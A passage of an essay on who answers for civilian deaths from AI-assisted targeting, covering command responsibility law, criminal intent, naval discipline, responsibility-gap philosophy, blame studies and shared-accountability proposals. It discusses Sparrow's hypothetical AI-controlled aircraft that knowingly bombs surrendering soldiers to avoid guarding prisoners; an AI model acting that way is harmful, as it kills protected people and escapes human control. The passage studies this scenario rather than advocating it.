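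Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains a more detailed version. Its elements closely match the conditions for fairly holding someone accountable for a decision.

| What prosecutors must prove about a military commander | Condition |
|---|---|
| The commander had effective command, or effective authority, and control over the forces that committed the crime | Authority and control |
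| The commander knew of the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known | Information |
| The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation | Control, and the authority to use it |

Prosecutors must also prove that the forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, and that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly. For civilian superiors, such as ministers, prosecutors must prove that the superior knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, not just that the superior should have known.

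**Effective authority and control.** Courts judge whether someone was a superior by their actual power, whatever their title. The leading case concerns Čelebići, a camp in Bosnia where Bosniak and Bosnian Croat forces held Serb prisoners in 1992 and guards murdered, tortured and raped some of them. In 1998 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Zdravko Mucić as the guards' superior because he had in fact run the camp, even though the prosecution had no formal document appointing him. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated military operations and had influence in the area but did not command the camp. It convicted the deputy commander, Hazim Delić, of crimes he had committed himself, but did not hold him responsible for the guards' crimes because he lacked the power to prevent or punish them.

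The appeal judges confirmed in 2001 that a superior must have the "material ability" to prevent or punish crimes, and that substantial influence is not enough. By this test, the harbour commander is the superior of the officer who forwards the files. The legal adviser is not that officer's superior, however much the commander relies on their advice, and neither is the contractor whose software ranks the buildings.

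**Knew or should have known.** The Čelebići appeal judges also held that superiors were not liable merely for failing to look for information. Superiors had to already have information that put them on notice, though it could be general. The judges gave the example of a commander who has heard that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or have been drinking before a mission. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is stricter, and judges at the International Criminal Court have read it as requiring commanders to actively seek information. Miller likewise describes a duty to seek out reasonably available information, so commanders may not rely unreasonably on others' assurances.

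The difference between the Čelebići and Rome Statute standards could decide a case about software. A commander who has received a report that a targeting system often mislabels clinics is on notice under both. A commander who never asked for the test results might escape liability under the Čelebići standard but not under the Rome Statute.

**Failure to prevent or punish.** Jean-Pierre Bemba sent his Congolese militia into the Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president resist a coup. His soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged there. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted him of failing to prevent or punish their crimes and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority found that many of the acts fell outside the charges. It also held that the trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties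 of commanding troops in another country or the measures Bemba had taken. These included setting up inquiries and writing to the country's authorities.

According to the majority in Bemba, a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. Judges must identify what that commander should have done at the time, and cannot simply compare the crimes with a list of things the commander might have done. Critics feared that the judgment would reward commanders who stayed away from their troops and ordered token investigations. The judgment's effect on headquarters that direct strikes from a distance depends on the measure in question. Bemba had limited means to investigate in a foreign country, but a commander anywhere can order staff to recheck a database.

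Command responsibility also raises a problem of fairness, as Alessandra Spadaro explained in a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2023). Courts convict superiors of their subordinates' war crimes, even though the superiors only failed to act. German law largely avoids this by punishing a failure to supervise as a separate offence, with a maximum of five years in prison for a deliberate failure and three for a negligent one. A lower penalty makes it easier to justify convicting someone for carelessness.

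### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Some lawyers have proposed applying command responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills civilians and nobody intended it. The weapon would count as the subordinate, and the commander would be liable for failing to control it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) examines whether the doctrine's elements, including the relationship between superior and subordinate, could apply to such weapons. The comparison has some appeal because a weapon, like a soldier, operates within an organised force and within limits that a commander sets.

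Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, objects that the doctrine of command responsibility presupposes a relationship between people, and that controlling a weapon is different. A commander controls soldiers by training them, giving them orders they can understand, and punishing disobedience, whereas someone controls a weapon by setting its target profile or cutting its power. The duty to punish cannot apply to a drone because a drone cannot be court-martialed.

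The requirement of a crime is an even greater obstacle. If a drone destroys a clinic because its software misidentified an ambulance as a missile launcher, the malfunction is not a war crime, because the drone had no criminal intent or knowledge. Courts could drop the mental element for machines, but the commander would then be liable for what would have been an innocent mistake if a soldier had made it.

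The same obstacle can protect commanders when all their subordinates are human. In the harbour case, the analyst, the officer and the legal adviser were at most careless, and none committed a war crime. The commander therefore had no crime to prevent, so command responsibility does not apply, even if the commander should have known the records were unreliable. The doctrine was designed for crimes such as the murder of prisoners, and it is poorly suited to a series of small, honest mistakes.

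Command responsibility still applies when people misuse AI. If an operator knowingly launched a weapon that could not distinguish clinics from barracks, the operator might commit a war crime, and a commander who knew and let it happen could be liable as a superior. In Jenks's example, a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one have both hit schools by mistake. Their commander sends them out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks argues that the commander is criminally liable if they knew or should have known that using either aircraft would break the law, and could have intervened but did not. For the AI-enabled aircraft, it would be simpler to charge the commander directly, as the person who used a weapon known to attack schools.

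It is less clear what commanders can foresee if a system learns and changes its behaviour during a mission. Jenks concludes that nobody is criminally liable for the first mistake if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. But he also considers a proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Corn for "procurement accountability". People who tested a weapon could be liable for failing to limit the risk that it would mistake schools for command posts, if they knew or should have known of that risk. This would place liability on the people who had the information, but it would be difficult to prove what they should have foreseen years before a strike.

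Miller uses command responsibility as a standard for designing weapons. He proposes that commanders must be able to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least where and for how long it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. The last requirement is a useful counterpart to the duty to punish, because a commander cannot discipline a drone but can withdraw it from use until engineers have found the fault.

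### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Because command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, prosecutors may instead have to charge the people who planned or approved a strike. Most cases then depend on the defendants' state of mind. The table describes five versions of the harbour commander, each of whom destroys the clinic.

| What the commander thinks | Legal term | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
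|---|---|---|
| Knows that the building is only a clinic and attacks it | Intent | Yes |
| Attacks a radio mast next door, knowing that the blast will destroy the clinic | Knowledge | Yes, if the civilian harm is clearly excessive |
| Suspects that it may be a clinic and attacks without checking | Recklessness | Disputed |
| Never considers the possibility, although a careful commander would have checked | Negligence | No |
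| Checks properly, but doctors moved in an hour ago | No fault | No |

The dispute over recklessness comes partly from treaty wording. Additional Protocol I refers to attacking civilians "wilfully". In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this included recklessness when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The Rome Statute refers to "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians, and Bo cites a 2008 International Criminal Court decision that required direct intent for this crime.

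Bo expects the law to move towards fault based on knowledge and risk, because people who work with AI mostly supervise it. She expects their typical failure to be an omission, such as not stopping an attack, and the main question to be whether they could foresee and understand the danger. Her prediction was untested when she wrote in 2025, because nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

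Software with a known error rate makes the line between knowledge and recklessness hard to draw. The officers who described Lavender said it was wrong in about 10% of cases. A commander who approved 100 targets from such a system without further checks would have a 90% chance of being right about each one. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 were right would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The commander would know almost for certain that some of the targets were civilians, but not which ones. This looks like knowledge if the 100 attacks are judged together as one campaign. But criminal charges normally concern particular attacks, and each of these carried a 10% risk of error.

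This is a good argument for making recklessness a crime in such cases. The main objection is that all attacks carry some risk to civilians, and the law of war permits commanders to take proportionate risks. A workable rule would therefore have to cover only risks that the commander recognised and had no adequate reason to take. A commander might be justified in spending only twenty seconds on checks when rockets are about to launch, but not when the target is a man asleep at home who will still be there tomorrow.

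In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo applies existing law to the strike. She explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one.

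That seems too strong as a judgment about intent. The target developers reportedly did not know the building was a school, and people can miss even obvious facts if they don't check. Recklessness is more plausible for any commander who saw the reported warnings about old intelligence and told staff to go ahead. But such a commander may have accepted only a general risk that something on the list was wrong, without suspecting this particular building. A court would need to know what the warnings contained and who read them.

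### What national military law adds

An international trial over Minab is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the International Criminal Court, which normally has jurisdiction only if the suspect's country or the country where the crime took place has accepted it. American authorities would probably have to bring any criminal case against the Americans involved.

Some people who could not be convicted under the law on war crimes can be convicted under American military law. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, dereliction of duty is an offence even when it results from simple negligence. A prosecutor would only have to prove that an analyst knew or should have known of a duty to update a record and carelessly failed to do it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the analyst meant to harm civilians or that anyone committed a war crime. More serious negligence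 that causes a death can amount to involuntary manslaughter. Because a vague duty is hard to prove, clear written duties are important for criminal law as well as for good practice.

The code is weaker than the Rome Statute on the liability of superiors, however, because it has no general rule of command responsibility. After American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, a court-martial tried their company commander, Captain Ernest Medina. The judge told the jury that it could convict Medina only if he had actually known about the killings, and the jury acquitted him. The United States had applied a less demanding standard to an enemy commander in 1946, when it executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. Yamashita denied knowing about the crimes and had lost contact with many of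 his troops.

Australia's criminal code makes commanders liable for their forces' crimes if they knew about them or were reckless about them, whereas under the Rome Statute it is enough that they should have known. The commander in the 90-second scenario could therefore face a stricter standard at the International Criminal Court than in an Australian court.

Armed forces often choose discipline over prosecution. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, and investigators concluded that those involved did not know they were firing on a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged nobody with a crime. Médecins Sans Frontières called the punishments inadequate. The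 punishments did reach people at several levels, which a trial of the crew would not have done. But the military was judging itself, and it did not name the people it disciplined, so the victims' families could not ask them to explain.

### Why navies dismiss captains

Navies hold captains to a stricter standard, which is the best counterexample to the idea that people should answer only for what they could know and control. US Navy Regulations describe a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship as "absolute" and state that delegating authority does not reduce it. In June 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors drowned. The Navy removed the captain from command even though he had been asleep in his cabin and the officers on watch had not called him.

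Bad data is no defence either. In January 2013 the minesweeper *Guardian* ran onto a reef in the Philippines. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had supplied the ship's digital chart, which placed the reef about eight nautical miles from its true position. The Navy dismissed the captain and three other crew members. The case closely resembles that of a commander who strikes a clinic because another agency's database is wrong.

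These cases show that an organisation can make someone answer for an outcome without first proving that the person directly caused it. One advantage is that captains know in advance that they cannot blame a subordinate or a chart, so they have a strong reason to check both. Another is that dismissal is easier to justify than prison, because nobody has a right to command a warship, and a navy can withdraw its confidence from a captain without declaring them guilty.

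But captains can do much to prevent the accidents that end their careers. The captain of the *Fitzgerald* had authority over the crew's training, the selection of watch officers, and when those officers had to wake him. The *Guardian*'s investigators found that its crew had another chart that disagreed with the faulty one, and had seen a lighthouse that was not where they expected it. Both captains met the three conditions to some extent, but before the accidents rather than during them.

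The conditions also mattered more as the possible punishment grew. Prosecutors at first accused the *Fitzgerald*'s captain of negligent homicide, but the Navy dropped all criminal charges and censured him. It also dismissed the vice admiral in charge of the region's fleet after another of his destroyers, the *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker two months after the *Fitzgerald*'s collision. Investigators found that crews across the fleet were overworked and poorly trained, which no captain could have fixed alone.

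The practice is therefore a reasonable model for a senior commander who chooses the targeting software, decides how many people review its output and sets the pace of strikes. Such a commander could lose the post over a strike on a clinic without any proof of personal carelessness about that building. The practice is a poor model for the Australian who has 90 seconds and an ally's software, and who chose none of those things. Its strictness also has a drawback, because officers who expect to lose their careers over any accident have a reason to hide near misses that others could learn from.

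Navies have not consistently applied the same standard to mistaken attacks. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Its captain remained in command until the following year, and the US Navy later gave him a medal for his service in that post.

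## Whether a machine can bear part of the responsibility

The captain of the *Fitzgerald* had some influence over whether his ship collided, even though he was asleep at the time. Some philosophers expect AI weapons to cause deaths over which nobody had even that much influence. If they are right, either nobody is to blame for those deaths or the machine is partly to blame.

People who call a machine "partly responsible" for a strike may mean that it helped cause the strike, that it is an agent, or that others can hold it to account. The causal claim is often true but proves little. The harbour software helped cause the clinic's destruction by ranking the building fourth, but so did the missile's fuel. Agency requires more than causation. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings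 to achieve them. A drone that searches a town for a radar signal and attacks the source plausibly meets this definition, but so does a wasp. To be accountable, a machine would also have to explain its decision to someone entitled to judge it, and face consequences.

### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap arises when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for deserving it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and therefore has control over it and is responsible for using it. People who burn down their house with a normal candle are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

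Machines that learn while in use do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to traffic by trial and error. One day they strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Engineers could not have removed all such errors in advance either, because the system learns by making them.

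Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI system, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system knows they are surrendering and has a reason to kill them, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI system does the same.

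Sparrow rules out the programmers, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns from experience, the less its choices reflect their work. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He also rules out the commander, whose orders influenced the system's choice but did not determine it. That leaves the machine. People could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and suffered in such a way that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

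The combined argument has this form:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had control over it.
2. The people who build and use a weapon that learns and chooses its own targets cannot foresee or control what it does.
3. Those people therefore do not deserve blame when it kills someone unlawfully.
4. The weapon does not deserve blame either, because nobody can punish it.
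5. So nobody deserves blame for the killing.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. It is therefore wrong to fight with such weapons.

Matthias concludes that nobody deserves blame, but he thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines, so law and morality must find some way to deal with the gap. Sparrow goes further and rejects autonomous weapons. He did not think the weapons of 2007 were autonomous enough to raise the problem, and compared them to long-range artillery. But he thought a version of the problem could arise even when a human makes the final decision, for example if a fighter pilot relies on AI to label aircraft as friend or foe.

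### Whether anyone controls the weapon

Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have some control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. A commander who leaves the weapon in its hangar prevents any harm it would have done. This control does not settle who is to blame, because blame depends crucially on what the commander could foresee. A commander could also prevent a murder by keeping a particular soldier in barracks, but nobody blames the commander for the murder if there was no reason to expect it.

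Matthias argues that foreseeing errors statistically does not help to assign responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that does not guarantee against errors. But someone deciding whether to use a weapon may need exactly this kind of statistic. From an error rate like the one reported for Lavender, a commander can estimate how many attacks will go wrong, though not which ones, and can be asked to defend accepting that number. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that people who use equipment they know to be dangerous and random are responsible for the harm it does. List also doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a machine's makers and operators.

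Armed forces can also choose how unpredictable a weapon is. Matthias argues that lifts must learn while they run, because the traffic in a building keeps changing. An army, however, could freeze a weapon's software before each mission and accept that it will adapt less well. Commanders who use a version that keeps learning are choosing to accept the additional risk of unpredictable behavior.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. He argues that nobody controls such children, so nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. But people do blame the adults who send them to fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in hostilities, not of the killings they committed. The law could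 likewise punish someone for the act of launching a dangerously unpredictable weapon.

There could still be a responsibility gap if a thoroughly tested weapon did something terrible that nobody had reason to expect. How often this would happen depends on the definition of a gap. Under a definition that List takes from Himmelreich, there is a gap only if a normal human who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. A human pilot who bombs a school after an unavoidable mistake does not deserve blame, so there is no gap when an AI system makes the same mistake. This is why Sparrow's example has to involve a deliberate massacre. The harbour case and the strike on Minab are unlike his example because in both the false label came from an old record that people could have checked.

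### Whether someone must be to blame

Sparrow gives two main reasons why someone must be responsible for deaths in war. The first is that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility is disrespectful. It treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The second is that war crimes would increase if there were nobody to prosecute. He accepts that some accidents leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame for the deaths they cause.

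Suppose that one weapon kills 100 civilians a year and investigators can always find someone to blame, while another kills 10 and they never can. Most civilians in the area would presumably prefer the second weapon, so having someone to blame doesn't outweigh everything else. But the second weapon's record may not stay so good if nobody faces consequences when it gets worse.

The relatives could also receive an explanation even if nobody deserved blame, as Duff's driver owes the owner of the parked car one. A commander who launched an unpredictable weapon can explain why they launched it, what the tests had shown and what limits were in place, even if it would be unfair to resent the commander for the particular deaths.

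Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of entity. But a practice flexible enough to always find someone responsible may do so by lowering the standard for responsibility, as happens when an organisation blames its operators for a faulty design. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, observe that much of this debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, including how much reactions such as resentment matter.

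In 2016, John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but there may be no suitable culprit. He later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. People cope by pretending that the choice was not tragic, by leaving it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Delegating the choice to a machine spares another person that burden, provided that society accepts that nobody will be to blame.

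This argument is humane when a hospital must choose which of two patients gets the last ventilator. It is less convincing for attacks, because a commander can often choose not to attack, and guilt may help make commanders careful. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues that leaders have no morally clean option, since every available path does harm. If so, a machine may ease commanders' feelings of guilt without relieving them of responsibility.

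### The case for machine accountability

Sparrow's argument also assumes that the weapon itself cannot deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that an agent can be morally good or evil without having free will or mental states. They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. On their account, an agent is good if all its actions respect a threshold that people set for acceptable behaviour, and evil if it violates that threshold. They call such an agent accountable but not responsible, and the remedies they propose include modifying, isolating and deleting it.

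An army could use this approach without settling any question about machine minds. It could decide that targeting software must never recommend a building recorded as a medical site, and withdraw any software that does. This would be like recalling a car with faulty brakes, because the army would find and remove the source of the harm without obtaining a justification from anyone. "Accountable" in this sense is closer to causal responsibility than to the relationship between an actor and a forum.

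List makes a more ambitious case by comparing AI systems with companies, courts and states. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List thinks the company should have been held responsible as an agent in its own right. He suggests that organised groups are already a kind of artificial intelligence, made of people instead of electronics, so it would be inconsistent to accept group responsibility but rule out AI responsibility in principle.

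List set three conditions for responsibility: an agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgment, have access to the information it needs to judge, and control its choice. He accepted in 2021 that existing AI systems did not meet these conditions, and that an entity does not become responsible merely because this would conveniently fill a gap in responsibility. A hurricane, for example, is not to blame for damage that nobody else caused. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems meet the conditions or a legal representative takes full responsibility for them.

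*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject companies as a model for AI altogether. Companies, like machines, do not suffer, which is a problem for Sparrow's claim that punishment requires suffering. An important difference is that a fine affects a company because its owners lose money and its managers fear for their jobs. A drone has nobody inside it for a fine to affect, so if the army pays the drone's fine, the army is being held to account.

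List's proposal for a legal representative is therefore more useful to armed forces than his argument that machines could be responsible. The proposal would work whether or not a machine could ever be a moral agent, and it would stop people from using "the algorithm did it" as an excuse.

### Answering to victims and accepting a duty

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that responsibility is a relation between people. She traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return. To be responsible, in her view, is to answer to other people, and everyone affected by an attack must count as a human being instead of a data point. She criticises the search for "responsible AI" because it focuses on whether systems comply with the law, although lawful acts are not always ethical.

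Schwarz points out that victims are owed an answer, which List's three conditions leave out, although the origin of a word cannot prove what machines are able to do. A few years ago it was enough to say that machines cannot discuss their reasons, as Nyholm did of self-driving cars. Language models now can, and they may change a recommendation when someone objects to it. But if the parents in Minab asked such a system why their children died, they would receive text from software that its owner could alter or replace the next day, and they would still want to know who had decided to rely on it.

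A complete record of the system's calculations would not be enough for accountability either. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* warns against confusing accountability for a decision with the ability to trace it. A log might show that an old database entry had raised a building's score, but a person would still have to justify acting on an old entry.

Punishing a machine is pointless for a similar reason. Engineers can prevent a repetition by retraining or deleting the software, whether or not it suffers. If the aim is to make the culprit understand and regret the wrong, deletion achieves nothing unless the machine can do both. Sparrow also notes that a machine that could truly suffer would itself deserve moral concern, so sending it to war would no longer spare armies the loss of someone who matters.

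Machines also cannot accept a duty as officers do. An officer who agrees to check a target knows that others are relying on the check, and can be ashamed of having skipped it. Software may perform the check more reliably, or even refuse a task, but it does so because of how its developers built it. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that being built in this way would deprive robots of the autonomy that responsibility requires, even if they had every other capacity. The argument is not conclusive, because upbringing and military training also shape officers. Philosophers have not settled whether a future machine could make commitments of its own, but armed forces assigning duties today need people who can already keep them and answer for breaking them.

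### Machines as supervised partners

Nyholm takes a middle position, in which machines are agents but do not act alone. If a parent tells a small child to rake the leaves and supervises, the two are collaborating, even though the child does most of the work. If an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who carries the gun, the adult is responsible for the robbery. In the same way, a military robot may do most of the work, but officers set the goals it pursues and can stop using it. If the robot's designers keep updating it to suit the officers, the designers may be responsible as well.

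Nyholm therefore thinks the hard question is which humans are most responsible, rather than whether any are. To answer it, he would ask who can start, take over or stop the robot, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. He adds that a person's role can make them responsible even if they don't directly control the robot.

The adult in Nyholm's bank example can step in during the robbery, whereas the officers in his military example stop using the robot if it fails to achieve their goals. That may prevent a second massacre but not the first. Nyholm accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of a machine altogether, and he says that people must design weapons they can control and update, or at least stop. His position therefore does not rule out responsibility gaps for every possible weapon, but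 it gives armed forces a reason not to build weapons that would create them.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, challenges the idea of a clear hierarchy with humans at the top. She argues that agency is distributed, arising from the interaction between people and machines, and can shift towards either. Her account fits the harbour commander, whose options the software's ranking had already narrowed. But it is about how a decision comes about, and a commander whose thinking a system has influenced can still be the only party able to answer for the result. If that influence left the commander no real choice, the people who introduced the system should have to explain why.

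### Whom onlookers blame

Ordinary people sometimes blame machines. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a robot that wrongly scored their performance, denying them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held the robot accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

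In *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz, participants read about a decision whether to bomb a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone. About 72% of participants were comfortable judging the AI system morally, but only 51% were comfortable judging the drone. Among participants comfortable making such judgments, more than 80% thought the decision-maker should launch the strike, whether it was a human or a machine. They assigned blame differently to humans and machines, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the pilot's choice.

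Blaming a machine does not necessarily mean blaming people less. Daniel Shank, Alyssa DeSanti and Timothy Maninger tested this in *When Are Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (2019). They rewrote four real incidents so that a human or an AI system decided alone, a human monitored an AI system, or an AI system advised a human. Participants faulted human monitors less than humans who decided alone or took advice. But participants faulted the AI system about as much in every arrangement, so the blame the monitors escaped did not simply move to the machine. If the same is true of war, the public may blame officers less as armed forces move from approving each action to monitoring actions that AI starts.

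Another experiment, reported in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020) by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, found a bias in the machine's favour. Participants judged fatal crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The two studies' results may differ because a driver who makes an obvious mistake is easier to blame than a monitor who merely fails to intervene. If so, an officer who approves a faulty recommendation could take more of the blame, because the approval is a visible act and the fault in the software may not be visible.

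*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Gabriel Lima and colleagues, 2021) also reports two studies with 3,559 participants, in which people wanted to punish automated systems but did not think that this would deter harm or provide retribution. This fits Danaher's retribution gap and suggests that an armed force could not satisfy the public for long by announcing that it had deleted the software. However, these studies mostly used short descriptions of invented events, and the relatives of real victims, or a court that has heard weeks of evidence, might judge differently.

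### The principle that states agreed in 2019

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons systems, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle is not legally binding. Chris Jenks, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls it beyond reasonable debate because machines cannot take on legal obligations. He explains that it was meant to calm fears of an accountability gap.

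The principle rules out one way of filling such a gap, but it does not guarantee that a human will deserve blame. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, come closer to guaranteeing this because they make humans responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development and use. Read literally, that wording would hold incidents involving AI to the stricter standard that Jenks questions.

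The 2019 principle makes better sense as a rule about delegation, under which a commander who gives a task to a machine remains answerable for doing so. It should cover decision-support systems too, because someone who fires a missile at a building that software recommended has still decided to use a weapon. But it does not specify which humans must answer. After the harbour strike, a state could comply by questioning only the commander, or by questioning the analyst and the developer as well.

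## How people share accountability for one decision

In a simplified version of the harbour strike, three people each meet a different one of the three conditions for fairly answering for a decision. The analyst has the information that nobody has confirmed the building's use for three years. The developer has the control, because they could make a small change to the code to show the age of each record or take old records off the list. The commander has the authority to refuse the strike. Nobody can answer for the clinic if doing so requires one person to meet all three conditions.

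### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He preferred to judge officials individually, making allowances for ignorance and compulsion, though he distrusted the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected blaming only the person in charge. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats an official who opposed a policy like one who pushed it through.

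AI adds to the number of people who contribute to a decision. Bo notes that armed forces mostly combine people with AI tools, instead of giving a whole task to one autonomous weapon. In 2018, a UN expert group discussed a chart that placed human involvement at every stage of a weapon's life, from development to use. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) warns against assuming that each point of human involvement adds accountability, because having more of them can make it harder to work out who is responsible. If a sixth person had to sign off the harbour strike, the families could question one more person, but the other five could also shift responsibility to that person.

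Holland Michel suggests asking whether each new tool will make people more or less accountable for harm. A tool can make mistakes rarer and still make it less likely that anyone answers for those that remain.

### One person accepts everything in advance

Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept responsibility for whatever the machines did, even if nothing but that agreement connected the person to the harm. In exchange, the person would enjoy the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility.

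Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more demanding version, the "moral gambit", in 2022. As Chomanski (2023) describes it in *A Moral Bind?*, armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only if some human has already accepted responsibility for what nobody could foresee. The people who design, develop or deploy the weapon hope that nothing unforeseen will happen, but must agree, willingly and as individuals, to take the blame if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard think that responsibility based on rank alone is nominal and risks creating scapegoats. They also rule out the gambit for lethal weapons, because the person taking it would be gambling with other people's lives.

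If the harbour commander had made such a pledge, the families would know whom to ask, and the commander would have a strong reason to find out how old the records were before approving anything. But the pledge would not give the commander the analyst's knowledge or any power over the developer's code. For the pledge to be fair, the army would first have to provide both. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this, and ask armed forces to give decision-makers technical training, timely information about the system and a record of how it was built.

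Agreeing to take the blame also probably does not make a person deserve it. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend defaults, but does not become dishonest if the friend turns out to be a cheat. Similarly, a general can agree to resign or pay damages if a weapon goes wrong, but whether the general deserves moral blame still depends on what they knew and could do, including whether they were reckless to make the pledge. The proposal therefore works better for deciding who must explain a strike, and who may lose their post over it, than for deciding who is guilty. Officers may also not be making the pledge freely if refusing means they will never be promoted.

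### Each person answers for their own part

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon should be divided according to each person's contribution. Developers would answer for behaviour that comes from the weapon's hardware and software, and officials would answer for what they allowed it to do.

This model matches blame to what people could have done differently, but it works poorly when each person's part looks acceptable on its own. Suppose the army's rules required the analyst to recheck records only every five years, the customer had asked the developer for a simpler screen, and the commander had followed the approval procedure exactly. All three can justify what they did, yet the analyst's knowledge never reached the commander, and nobody was responsible for making sure that it did.

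Investigators may also be unable to work out what part each person played, either because the software is opaque or because, as Taddeo and Blanchard point out, a state withholds its records.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi suggested a way to cover the gaps in responsibility between people. Everyone in the network that caused a harm would count as fully responsible for it, whether or not they were careless. He intended this to give every member a reason to improve what the network does, not to hand out punishment. The analyst would then have a reason to telephone the commander's staff about the record. But the incentive works only on people who can influence the others, and a junior analyst may have no way to contact the staff.

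### The organisation answers as a body

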